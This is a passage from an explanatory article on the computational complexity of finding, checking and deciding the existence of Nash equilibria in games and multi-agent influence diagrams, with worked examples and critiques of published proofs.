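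Equilibria fit this pattern through a 1928 result by Emanuel Sperner. For simplicity, we can picture the policy profiles as filling a triangle. Nash gave a continuous function that moves each profile towards actions that do better than the agent's current average, so only equilibria don't move. We then divide the triangle into tiny ones and colour every corner red, blue or green according to the direction in which the function moves it. A tiny triangle with all three colours must lie near a point that doesn't move, because its corners are close together but move in incompatible directions.

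To find a tiny triangle with all three colours, we can treat every side with one red end and one blue end as a door. Such a triangle has one door, and every other tiny triangle has two or none. We can arrange the colours on the outer edge so that only one door leads in from outside. A walk that enters there and continues through doors can end only in a three-coloured triangle, because no other triangle has a single door. Keeping the red ends on the left gives the walk a direction, so the nearby colours determine both the next triangle and the previous one. The rules for finding these two triangles are the two programs of an End of the Line problem.

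The walk ends at only an approximate equilibrium. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an exact equilibrium with rational probabilities, and another path of the same kind leads to it.

### Irrational probabilities

With three players, every equilibrium may involve irrational numbers, even if all the payoffs are whole numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. If both show tails, Bob pays Alice 1. If both show heads, he pays her 1, or 2 if Carol has raised the stakes. Carol pays 1 to raise them, and if she does, she gets 6 when Alice and Bob both show heads.

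Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that Alice and Bob show heads, and $c$ the probability that Carol raises the stakes. Alice is indifferent when $b(1+c) = 1 - b$, and Bob when $a(1+c) = 1 - a$, so $a = b = 1/(2+c)$. Carol is indifferent when $6ab = 1$. The only equilibrium is therefore

$$a = b = \frac{1}{\sqrt6} \approx 0.408, \qquad c = \sqrt6 - 2 \approx 0.449.$$

No algorithm can write these probabilities out as fractions. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis therefore defined FIXP, the class of problems that ask for an exact fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. They showed that finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is FIXP-complete. They also showed that if the function may multiply variables only by constants, the problems are exactly those in PPAD. Two-player games fall in this simpler class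 because each player's expected payoff from an action is linear in the other's probabilities. Carol's payoff, by contrast, contains the product $ab$, which produces the square root.

### Building arithmetic out of small games

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that any problem in PPAD translates into a game. In their proof, the players carry out a computation. Each player has two actions, 0 and 1, and represents a number between 0 and 1 by the probability of choosing 1.

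An output player with number $z$ and a helper can add the numbers $x$ and $y$ of two other players. The helper gets an expected payoff of $x + y$ from action 0 and $z$ from action 1. The output player gets 1 for choosing a different action from the helper and 0 otherwise.

- If $z < x + y$, the helper chooses 0, so the output player chooses 1 with certainty. This is consistent only if $x + y > 1$.
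- If $z > x + y$, the helper chooses 1, so the output player chooses 0 with certainty. Then $z = 0$, which contradicts $z > x + y$.

So $z = \min(x+y, 1)$ in every equilibrium. If the inputs are 0.3 and 0.4, the helper randomises evenly, which makes the output player willing to choose 1 with probability 0.7. The input players' payoffs don't depend on the helper or the output player, so the addition doesn't affect their incentives.

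Other small games subtract, multiply by a constant, compare two numbers or perform logical operations. The proof then goes through three stages:

1. Translate End of the Line into the problem of finding a fixed point of a function on a cube.
2. Combine small games into a large one that computes this function. Some players represent the coordinates of a point, others calculate how far the function moves it, and the result feeds back into the coordinates. In equilibrium the coordinates must equal the result, so the point can't move. The large game has many players, but each one's payoff depends on only a few others.
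3. Compress the large game into one with a few players.

In the second stage, the comparison game can return anything when its two inputs are nearly equal. The players need comparisons to read the binary digits of the coordinates, so some readings may be wrong. The proof therefore computes the function at many points close together and averages the results, so that a few wrong readings don't matter.

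In the third stage, the proof divides the original players into groups and gives each group a lawyer. Each lawyer picks one client and an action for that client, and receives the payoff that client would get. Lawyers might pick only the clients with the highest payoffs, so the proof adds a form of matching pennies, with much larger payoffs, over which clients they pick. This makes them pick every client about equally often. How often a lawyer chooses each action when picking a given client then gives that client's strategy in an equilibrium of the large game.

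This works with three lawyers. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng reduced the number to two, which many had expected to be an easier case. Two lawyers are enough because the computation can be done without multiplying two variables. Each player's payoff can then be a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games with its neighbours, which makes the large game a polymatrix game.

Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng also extended the proof to larger errors. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pure-Circuit* that the original proof covered approximate equilibria only if the permitted gain from deviating was exponentially small. The later proof covers a gain that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. It therefore rules out any algorithm that runs in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the accuracy, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

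### What this means for a block

Fox and colleagues extend the result to MAIDs with a short reduction. Any game given as a payoff table can be written as a MAID in which each agent has one decision, with its strategies as the actions, and one utility variable that depends on every decision. The MAID has no chance variables or information edges. It has the same equilibria as the table, so finding a mixed equilibrium of a MAID is PPAD-hard. Each agent decides only once, so the difficulty does not depend on what agents remember.

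In general, every decision in such a diagram relies on every other, so the whole game is a single block. With two agents, the diagram has four nodes and a treewidth of 2. Low treewidth makes expected payoffs quick to calculate, but it doesn't make an equilibrium quick to find. Having few decisions doesn't either, because the difficulty can come from the number of actions at each one.

Some blocks are easy to solve because of their payoffs. Linear programming solves any two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Cai and Daskalakis extended this to polymatrix games in which every pair of neighbours plays such a game, whatever the structure of the graph.

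### Graphical games

Michael Kearns, Michael Littman and Satinder Singh introduced graphical games in 2001, in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*. Each player is a node, and all players move once, at the same time. A player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. With $n$ players, $m$ actions each and at most $d$ neighbours per player, the game needs $n \cdot m^{d+1}$ payoffs instead of $n \cdot m^n$. For twenty players with two actions and two neighbours each, that is 160 numbers instead of about 21 million.

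Arrows in a graphical game show whose action affects whose payoff, while arrows in a relevance graph show whose decision rule an agent needs to know. The two sets of arrows match if everybody moves at once and each arrow represents a real effect, but they can differ when agents observe something. The first taxi's choice of hotel affects the second taxi's payoff, but the second taxi doesn't need to know the first's decision rule because it sees the choice. In the hiring game, the worker's degree doesn't affect the firm's payoff, but the firm needs to know the worker's decision rule to infer temperament from the degree.

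If neighbours affect each other's payoffs, each link between them becomes a two-decision cycle in the relevance graph. A connected graphical game of this kind is therefore a single block, even if its graph is a tree, so any reduction in computation must come from the sparse pattern of payoffs inside the block.

### An algorithm for trees

Kearns, Littman and Singh gave an algorithm called TreeNash for graphical games on trees with two actions per player. It picks one player as the root and makes two passes over the tree.

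In the first pass, from the leaves to the root, each player $V$ sends a table to the next player $W$ on the way to the root. The table lists the pairs $(w, v)$ of probabilities for which $V$ and everybody behind $V$ could be in equilibrium, if $W$ plays $w$ and $V$ plays $v$. A leaf lists the pairs where $v$ is a best reply to $w$. Any other player $V$ lists $(w, v)$ if there are probabilities for the players just behind it that

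- appear together with $v$ in the tables they sent, and
- make $v$ a best reply, given $w$.

The table also records these probabilities as witnesses. In the second pass, the root chooses a probability that is a best reply to values allowed by the tables it received. Each player's choice then determines the choices of the players behind it through the recorded witnesses.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol live in a row, and each decides whether to switch on a porch light. Alice gets 1 if her light matches Bob's. Bob gets 1 if his matches Alice's, plus 2 if it differs from Carol's. Carol gets 1 if she leaves her light off, 3 if she and Bob both switch theirs on, and 0 if she switches hers on but Bob doesn't. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that Alice, Bob and Carol switch on their lights, and make Carol the root.

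In Alice's table, $a = 1$ if $b > 1/2$, $a = 0$ if $b < 1/2$, and $a$ can be anything if $b = 1/2$. Bob gains $1 + 2a - 4c$ from switching his light on, so his table is as follows.

| Carol's probability $c$ | Bob's probability $b$ | Witness for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1/4 | 1 | $a = 1$ |
| exactly 1/4 | anything from 0 to 1/2 | $a = 0$ |
| from 1/4 to 3/4 | 0, 1/2 or 1 | $a = 0$, $(4c-1)/2$ or 1 |
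| exactly 3/4 | anything from 1/2 to 1 | $a = 1$ |
| at least 3/4 | 0 | $a = 0$ |

Carol gains $3b - 1$ from switching her light on. If $b$ is above 1/3, she would choose $c = 1$, but the table pairs $c = 1$ only with $b = 0$. If $b$ is below 1/3, she would choose $c = 0$, but the table pairs $c = 0$ only with $b = 1$. So $b$ must be 1/3, which the table pairs only with $c = 1/4$. In the second pass, Carol plays 1/4, Bob plays 1/3, and Alice follows the witness and leaves her light off.

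TreeNash represents all the equilibria, but its tables cover a continuous range of probabilities. Kearns, Littman and Singh either round the probabilities to a grid, which gives an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, or store the tables exactly, which can take exponential time.

### Exact equilibria on trees and paths

Littman, Kearns and Singh then proposed a polynomial-time version that keeps only part of each table and was meant to find one exact equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited* (Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg, 2006) showed that this version doesn't always return an equilibrium.

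The porch lights show why trimming a table is dangerous, though they aren't the counterexample from that paper. Suppose we replaced Bob's table with a simpler curve, with $b = 1$ for $c$ below 3/4, $b = 0$ for $c$ above 3/4, and a vertical line joining the two. Every value of $c$ would still have an allowed value of $b$. But Carol needs $b = 1/3$, which this curve reaches at $c = 3/4$. Alice would then leave her light off, and Bob would do better to leave his off too, so the vertical line contains points that aren't in the real table.

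Elkind and colleagues gave a correct algorithm that finds all equilibria of a two-action game on a path in quadratic time, and they extended it to cycles. It also works on trees, but the number of pieces in its tables can grow exponentially when the tree branches. They showed that any algorithm of this type has the same problem, even on trees where each player has few neighbours. They also proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two-action games on some graphs that contain cycles but have bounded pathwidth, a measure of how far a graph is from a path.

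When players have more actions, finding an equilibrium is hard even on trees and paths. *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2020) proves this for trees with up to 20 actions per player and paths with up to 400. Earlier proofs used a separate player for each step of a computation, which requires a graph with cycles. The computation in this proof needs only a fixed number of values at any moment, so one player can represent them all and pass them to the next player along the path. Neither result covers branching trees with two actions per player.

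A path of this kind becomes a MAID of treewidth 2 if each agent has a separate utility variable for each neighbour. So an exact equilibrium can be hard to find even if every agent interacts with only two others and there are no chance variables. Approximate equilibria are easier to find. Luis Ortiz and Mohammad Irfan gave an algorithm that computes one on trees when the number of actions is fixed, in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the accuracy.

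### Deterministic equilibria and action-graph games

A sparse graph helps more if the agents can't randomise, because the tables then have finitely many entries. Deciding whether a deterministic equilibrium exists is NP-complete for graphical games, even with two actions and at most three neighbours per player. But Georg Gottlob, Gianluigi Greco and Francesco Scarcello showed that it is tractable when both the treewidth and the number of neighbours are small.

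The standard method works through the graph in small overlapping groups of players. For each group, it records which combinations of actions by the members and their neighbours could be part of an equilibrium. With at most $\alpha$ actions and $\Delta$ neighbours per player, and treewidth $t$, the running time is $\alpha^{(\Delta+1)t}$ times a polynomial. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (Lampis and Lu, 2026) reduces the exponent to $\lfloor 2\Delta/3 + 1 \rfloor\, t$. With two actions and three neighbours per player, and treewidth 5, this cuts the exponential factor from about a million to about 33,000.

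A 2015 algorithm by Antonis Thomas and Jan van Leeuwen supposedly removed the number of neighbours from the exponent. Lampis and Lu show that it is flawed and that no such algorithm exists under a standard assumption in complexity theory. They do so by turning the problem of finding a group of mutually connected nodes in a network into a graphical game whose treewidth depends only on the size of the group, but in which some players have many neighbours.

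Action-graph games, which Navin Bhat and Kevin Leyton-Brown introduced in 2004, use a different kind of sparse graph, in which the nodes are actions instead of players. A player's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others chose each neighbouring action. For example, ice-cream sellers choosing places on a beach might care only about how many rivals are at the same place or the places next to it.

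Here, Daskalakis, Grant Schoenebeck, Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant showed in 2009 that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete on some trees if the number of kinds of player is unlimited. A player may be able to choose between actions in distant parts of the tree, which links those parts even though the graph does not. If the treewidth is bounded and the number of kinds of player is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium to any fixed accuracy.

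### How close can a fast algorithm get?

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. A well-supported $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is stricter, because every action a player plays with positive probability must have an expected payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the best action's.

Aviad Rubinstein proved that finding an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of a many-player polymatrix game is PPAD-hard for some fixed $\varepsilon$, but that constant was tiny and unspecified. To get useful constants, Deligkas and colleagues introduced a simpler starting problem called Pure-Circuit. The task is to assign values of 0, 1 or "garbage" that satisfy every gate of a logical circuit, which may contain loops. A NOT gate must turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, but may return anything if its input is garbage. The garbage value is needed because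 some circuits, such as three NOT gates in a ring, have no solution in 0s and 1s.

A further gate, PURIFY, rules out setting everything to garbage, which would satisfy all the other gates. It has one input and two outputs, and copies an input of 0 or 1 to both. If the input is garbage, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. Finding a solution is PPAD-complete.

In *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022), a player represents 0 or 1 by always choosing that action, and garbage by randomising. A NOT gate is a player whose payoff is 1 for doing the opposite of its neighbour and 0 for doing the same. This translation of circuits into games tolerates large errors. If the neighbour always chooses 0, the player gets 1 less from choosing 0 than from choosing 1, so it must choose 1 even in a well-supported equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.99$.

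Chen, Deng and Teng's proof for two players used generalised circuits, which are looped circuits that do arithmetic as well as logic. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) have since found the exact threshold for these circuits in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*.

| Problem | PPAD-hard for $\varepsilon$ below | Polynomial-time algorithm for $\varepsilon$ of |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised circuits | 1/6 | 1/6 or more |
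| Two-action graphical games | 1/2 | 1/2 or more |
| The same, well-supported | 1 | 1 (any profile will do) |
| Two-action polymatrix games | 0.088 | 1/3 or more |
| The same, well-supported | 1/3 | 1/3 or more |

The algorithm for two-action graphical games has every player choose each action with probability 1/2. Each player then chooses a best reply at least half the time and so loses at most 1/2. Since any graphical game is also a MAID, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss for MAIDs in general, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. The threshold for well-supported equilibria is lower when each payoff depends on few other players. With at most $d$ of them, it is $1 - 2/(2^d + 1)$, which is 0.6 for $d = 2$.

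Two-player games are easier to approximate. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that if one draws about $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ actions at random from each player's equilibrium policy, where $N$ is the number of actions, playing the drawn actions equally often gives an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with positive probability. It is therefore enough to search all small collections of actions, which takes time

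$$N^{O((\log N)/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this running time is quasi-polynomial, or slightly more than polynomial. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that this running time is essentially the best possible for some fixed $\varepsilon$, assuming PPAD-ETH, the conjecture that End of the Line takes exponential time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used GPT-5.6 to show that the factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ is also essentially necessary as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

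Polynomial-time algorithms can still reach larger values of $\varepsilon$. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the best guarantee is about 0.31 for two players and just above 1/2 for three. The guarantees approach 1 as the number of players grows, and every profile is a 1-equilibrium. Deng and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable under PPAD-ETH, because for every fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1 there is a number of players at which finding an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium takes more than polynomial time, even if all payoffs are 0 or 1 and the players are interchangeable.

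### What the hardness results rest on

Finding an equilibrium is provably PPAD-complete, but the claim that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms is still a conjecture. Proving it would also show that P ≠ NP. The main evidence for it comes from cryptography. One can build an End of the Line problem whose points are the successive stages of a long computation, each with a short proof that it is correct. Reaching the end then requires doing the whole computation, unless one can forge a proof.

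*No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists many cryptographic assumptions that each imply PPAD is hard. They include the security of certain methods for obfuscating programs and strong versions of standard assumptions about lattices and discrete logarithms. Several are independent of each other, and a polynomial-time algorithm for finding equilibria would disprove them all.

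Batziou and colleagues' own result is about supermodular games, in which a player who raises its action gives the others a reason to raise theirs. Such games always have a deterministic equilibrium, but the researchers show that finding one takes more than polynomial time under some of the same assumptions. ChatGPT 6-Astra discovered the first version of the proof, which the researchers then simplified.

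Under a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved ETH (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). PPAD-completeness doesn't depend on ETH. The bounds for approximate equilibria depend on PPAD-ETH, which the announced result doesn't directly contradict. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms save only logarithmic factors in the exponent, which PPAD-ETH already allows.

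Golowich's bound also depends on the PCP for PPAD conjecture. As *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) explains, the conjecture is that, for some fixed fraction and some fixed error, finding a solution to a generalised circuit is PPAD-hard even if that fraction of the gates may fail completely and the others may be off by that error. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of a strong form, in which the translation barely increases the size of the problem. That proof would leave Golowich's bound dependent only on PPAD-ETH.

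Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein showed that PCP for PPAD would also make it PPAD-hard to find a profile in which only most players are close to a best reply, in two-action polymatrix games where each player has at most three neighbours. But the permitted fraction of failures can't be large. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm for generalised circuits when more than a fifth of the gates may fail, no matter how accurate the others must be.

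## How hard is it to check an equilibrium, or to tell whether one exists?

Checking an equilibrium in a MAID can be much harder than checking one in a payoff table, because an agent may have too many policies to try, and even one policy's expected payoff can be hard to calculate. If an agent's own decisions depend on one another in a cycle, it may also be hard to tell whether the MAID has a behavioural equilibrium.

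### Questions about a lamp

Suppose a logical circuit connects many switches to a lamp, so that some switch settings light it and others don't. Each class of problems below contains a question about the lamp that is complete for the class, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class.

| Class | Question |
|---|---|
| NP | Can you light the lamp? |
| coNP | Does the lamp stay dark whatever you do? |
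| PP | If a fair coin sets each switch, is the lamp more likely to be on than off? |
| NP$^{\text{PP}}$ | Can you set some switches so that, when coins set the rest, the lamp is more likely to be on than off? |
| coNP$^{\text{PP}}$ | Is it impossible to do that? |
| NEXPTIME | Coins set some switches. Several people each see different coins and then set one switch each. Can they agree on rules in advance that light the lamp however the coins land? |

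A combination that lights the lamp is a short proof of "yes" to the NP question. No short proof is known for the answer to the PP question, because checking it may require counting the combinations. The superscript in NP$^{\text{PP}}$ means that whoever checks the proof may consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any PP question immediately.

NEXPTIME allows proofs of exponential length. A person who sees 50 coins needs a rule with $2^{50}$ entries, so writing down the agreed rules can take exponential time. Gary Peterson, John Reif and Salman Azhar proved in 2001 that this kind of question is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for the other classes in the table this is only a conjecture.

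### Three questions about a diagram

Fox and colleagues study three yes-or-no questions about MAIDs with behavioural policies:

- Given everybody else's policies, can agent $i$ get an expected payoff above $q$?
- Is a given policy profile a Nash equilibrium?
- Does the MAID have a Nash equilibrium?

The following results assume that variables have two values, probabilities are fractions, and each variable has few enough parents for all the tables to have polynomial size. The results are given as originally stated, but the entries for existence need the qualifications below.

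| Question | In general | Bounded treewidth | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a reply worth more than $q$? | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete | NP-complete | PP-complete if the agent has few decisions with few observations |
| Is this profile an equilibrium? | coNP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-hard without chance variables |
| Is there any equilibrium? | NEXPTIME-hard | – | NEXPTIME-complete without chance variables |

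### Why a good reply can be hard to find

Suppose an agent sets some of the lamp's switches without observing anything, and coin flips set the others. Chance variables compute the circuit one gate at a time, and the agent gets 1 if the lamp is on and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected payoff is the probability that the lamp is on. Deciding whether this payoff can exceed 1/2 is therefore the NP$^{\text{PP}}$ question about the lamp.

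For example, suppose the agent controls $x_1$ and $x_2$, coins set $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and the lamp is on when

$$(x_1 \text{ or } y_1) \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ or } y_2 \text{ or } y_3) \text{ and not } (x_1 \text{ and } x_2).$$

The lamp is on with probability 3/4 if the agent switches on only $x_1$, 1/2 if only $x_2$, 3/8 if neither and 0 if both, so the answer is yes. With $k$ switches and $n$ coins, the agent has $2^k$ deterministic policies, and the expected payoff of each depends on the $2^n$ ways the coins can land.

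The problem is in NP$^{\text{PP}}$ because an agent that isn't absent-minded always has a deterministic best reply. That reply is short enough to serve as a certificate, and a PP oracle can compare its expected payoff with $q$.

If the agent has few decisions, each with few observations, one can try all its deterministic policies. Evaluating each policy still requires probabilistic inference, which is PP-complete even if the agent has no decisions and one only has to calculate its expected payoff.

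Bounded treewidth makes inference fast but leaves the problem of coordinating the agent's decisions. Suppose the lamp lights only if $m$ conditions all hold, such as "switch 2 is up, switch 5 is down or switch 9 is up". Finding a combination that satisfies them all is a standard NP-complete problem. A MAID can represent it as a chain:

1. Chance picks one of the $m$ conditions at random.
2. The condition's number passes along a chain of chance variables, one for each switch.
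3. If a switch satisfies the condition, the chance variable for that switch replaces the number with "satisfied", and this value passes along the rest of the chain.
4. The agent gets 1 if the last value is "satisfied" and 0 otherwise.

The expected payoff is the fraction of the $m$ conditions that the agent's settings satisfy, so it exceeds $1 - 1/m$ only if the settings satisfy every condition. The treewidth is 2, which makes any one policy easy to evaluate, but finding the right policy is still NP-hard. Fox and colleagues use a reduction of this kind.

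The agent's decisions in the chain rely on one another, but an agent with sufficient recall (no cycle among its own decisions) can optimise them one at a time, each after the decisions it relies on. With bounded treewidth, this takes polynomial time however many decisions there are. Fox and colleagues suggest that the problem is generally tractable only if inference is easy and the number of decisions is limited, but with sufficient recall the number of decisions need not be limited.

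If the agent in the chain remembered all its earlier settings, the cycle would disappear. The difficulty would remain, because the last of $n$ decisions would have $n-1$ parents, and treewidth is at least the number of parents of any variable.

When decisions have few observations, a fast method for answering the yes-or-no question can also be used to find a best reply. The procedure first varies $q$ to find the highest achievable payoff. It then tries fixing each possible rule at the first decision, keeps one that leaves this payoff achievable, and moves on to the next decision. Each chosen rule must stay fixed while later ones are chosen. Otherwise, if an agent earns 1 for setting two switches the same way, the procedure might pick "up" for the first and "down" for the second, since each belongs to some best policy.

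### Checking a profile

We can prove that a profile isn't an equilibrium by naming one agent and a policy that would earn that agent more, so the checking problem is in coNP$^{\text{PP}}$. It is also hard for that class. To see why, suppose the agent with the lamp can also choose a safe payoff of 1/2 instead of depending on the lamp. Taking the safe payoff is an equilibrium exactly when no setting of the agent's switches makes the lamp more likely to be on than off.

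Fox and colleagues also state that checking stays coNP$^{\text{PP}}$-hard when the relevance graph has no cycle, but this is very unlikely to be right. Without a cycle, one can find each agent's best payoff by optimising its decisions in order, using a PP oracle to compare the actions, so the problem is in P$^{\text{PP}}$, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a PP oracle. If it were also coNP$^{\text{PP}}$-hard, NP$^{\text{PP}}$ would equal P$^{\text{PP}}$, which most theorists doubt. The reduction with the lamp doesn't apply here, because its decisions depend on one another.

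Fox and colleagues show that when the relevance graph has no cycle, one can find a deterministic equilibrium in polynomial time if each decision has a limited number of observations and checking for a better reply takes polynomial time. Bounded treewidth ensures both conditions. One then optimises a single decision at a time, as in the game of the poisoned tree.

### Is there an equilibrium at all?

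A behavioural equilibrium can fail to exist only if some agent's own decisions form a cycle. Fox and colleagues cite *Partial Order Games* (2021) for the hardness of deciding whether one exists. That paper studies games without chance variables. In these games, a graph shows which earlier decisions each decision-maker can see, and a logical circuit gives the payoffs. The paper proves that deciding whether such a game has a deterministic equilibrium is NEXPTIME-complete.

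The difficulty comes from the size of the policies. One of the article's examples has four decisions with two actions each, which gives 16 possible outcomes but 512 policy profiles. The second number is larger because a decision that observes two others has 16 possible rules, and each of the two decisions that observe one other has four.

NEXPTIME-hardness should therefore apply only to MAIDs in which some decisions have many observations, so that decision rules can be exponentially larger than the diagram. If every decision has few observations, as Fox and colleagues' assumption about table sizes implies, a behavioural profile consists of polynomially many probabilities. One can then write the equilibrium conditions as polynomial inequalities and use general algorithms to decide in exponential time whether any profile satisfies them. The problem could then be NEXPTIME-hard only if every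 problem in NEXPTIME had an exponential-time algorithm, which few theorists believe.

The claim that existence is in NEXPTIME without chance variables has a different gap. Fox and colleagues ask about behavioural equilibria, but their proof sketch adapts an algorithm for deterministic ones. They argue that because the game is deterministic, there are at most about $2^{|\boldsymbol{V}|}$ policy profiles to consider. But agents can still randomise without chance variables, so there are infinitely many behavioural profiles. The game with the film star and the robot has no chance variables, and its only equilibrium is random, so a search through deterministic profiles would wrongly report that none exists. The figure of $2^{|\boldsymbol{V}|}$ also counts outcomes, not policy profiles, as the example with 16 outcomes and 512 profiles shows. The sketch therefore supports membership in NEXPTIME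 for deterministic equilibria but leaves it unproved for behavioural ones.

The hardness argument also has a gap, because a game without a deterministic equilibrium may still have one in which players randomize. A construction from work on game trees can close this gap.

### Games written out as trees

Calculating an expected payoff in a game tree takes time proportional to the tree's size. A behavioural policy is no larger than the tree, since it has one entry for each action at each information set. Any hardness therefore comes from choosing the policies.

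Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that one can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time if both players have perfect recall. They also showed that, without perfect recall, it is NP-hard to decide whether even a lone player can reach a given expected payoff.

Jean Blair, David Mutchler and Michael van Lent proved in 1996 that deciding whether a deterministic equilibrium exists is NP-hard even in zero-sum games with perfect recall, but their proof uses chance moves. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen show in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* that without chance moves, one can list all the outcomes of deterministic equilibria in a two-player game with perfect recall in time proportional to the size of the game tree. Deterministic policies lead to a single leaf when there are no chance moves. A leaf is an equilibrium outcome if each player can respond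 to any departure by the other from the path to that leaf so that the departure is unprofitable, and one pass over the tree tests this for every leaf.

For a forgetful player without chance moves, deterministic policies are also the easy case. Hansen and colleagues show that finding a lone player's best deterministic policy takes linear time, while deciding whether any behavioural policy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard. The best probabilities can even be irrational. In their example, an absent-minded player who chooses left with probability $p$ expects

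$$-2p^3 - (1-p)^3,$$

which is highest at $p = \sqrt2 - 1$.

They also prove that deciding whether a behavioural equilibrium exists is NP-hard, even in a two-player zero-sum game without chance moves. Their proof turns a list of $m$ conditions on true-or-false variables into the following game:

1. Player 1 picks a condition twice, without remembering at the second pick whether there was a first. If the two picks differ, player 1 loses $m^3$ and the game ends.
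2. Player 2 gives a truth value to each of the condition's three variables, seeing only one variable at a time and not the condition.
3. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the condition is false, and nothing otherwise.

If some assignment makes all the conditions true, player 2 can use it to hold player 1's payoff to 0, which gives an equilibrium. Suppose no assignment does. In any equilibrium, the penalty would force player 1 to pick one condition with probability above $1 - 1/m$. Player 2 can make that condition true, which leaves player 1 with less than $1/m$. But player 2's most likely truth values must make some other condition false, and player 1 would win with probability at least 1/8 by always picking that one. For $m \geq 8$, player 1 would therefore gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium.

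*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) studies games in which players' memory lapses all stem from forgetting their own earlier actions. Finding a best reply in these games takes polynomial time, but problems about the existence of an equilibrium are still NP-hard.

### How much harder than NP?

Tewolde and colleagues locate the existence problem for trees more precisely. They combine two games. Player 2 first chooses whether to exit, which pays both players 0, or continue. If player 2 continues, a coin decides which of two zero-sum games they play:

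- One is a penalty shoot-out with a forgetful shooter, player 1, which lacks an equilibrium for the same reason as forgetful Bob's version of matching pennies. Whatever player 1 does, player 2 has a reply that holds player 1 to 0 or less.
- The other is a game $\Gamma$ in which it is hard to tell how much player 1 can guarantee.

If player 2 continues with positive probability, the players can't be in equilibrium, because they may reach the shoot-out. So player 2 must exit in any equilibrium, and will do so only if player 1 can guarantee at least 0 in $\Gamma$. The combined game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when player 1 has such a guarantee.

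For a suitable $\Gamma$, deciding whether an exact equilibrium exists is hard for the existential theory of the reals ($\exists\mathbb{R}$), the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. The problem belongs to $\exists\forall\mathbb{R}$, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether some real numbers satisfy such conditions for all values of certain others. Here the first numbers describe the equilibrium and the others describe the possible deviations.

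The approximate version of the problem is to distinguish games that have an exact equilibrium from those without even an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. It is complete for $\Sigma_2^{\text{P}}$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is NP with an NP oracle. An analogous problem is to decide whether you can set some of the switches controlling a lamp so that it is on however someone else sets the rest. If the total number of actions at all information sets is fixed, deciding whether an equilibrium exists takes polynomial time.

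Chance moves don't change these results, because an absent-minded player can replace them. Suppose such a player chooses left or right twice. Left then right leads to one part of the game, right then left leads to another, and choosing the same direction twice pays 0. If the player chooses left with probability $p$, each part is reached with probability $p(1-p)$. If both parts have positive payoffs for that player, $p = 1/2$ is best, so the player acts as a fair coin.

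The construction with the shoot-out also repairs the hardness argument for MAIDs. Let $\Gamma$ be the lamp game from the definition of NEXPTIME, but with one forgetful agent, player 1, setting all the switches that people set in the original game. This agent gets 0 if the lamp is on and −1 if it is off. The combined MAID has a behavioural equilibrium exactly when some set of rules always lights the lamp, so deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NEXPTIME-hard. The repaired argument uses chance variables for the coins and the circuit and needs decisions with many observations.

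The results for trees and diagrams are compatible because they measure the size of the same game differently. In general, a small diagram can require long calculations and very large decision rules, which a tree writes out in full. Bounded treewidth rules out both. The equilibrium conditions then need only a short series of additions and multiplications, so deciding whether an exact equilibrium exists is in $\exists\forall\mathbb{R}$ for diagrams too.

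### Letting each decision point reason alone

Tewolde and colleagues also study two weaker kinds of equilibrium, which treat a forgetful agent as several selves, one for each information set. Each self chooses the best action, taking the behaviour of the others as given. If no agent is absent-minded, this means that every decision rule is best given all the rest. Some profiles in forgetful Bob's game meet this condition, even though the game has no Nash equilibrium.

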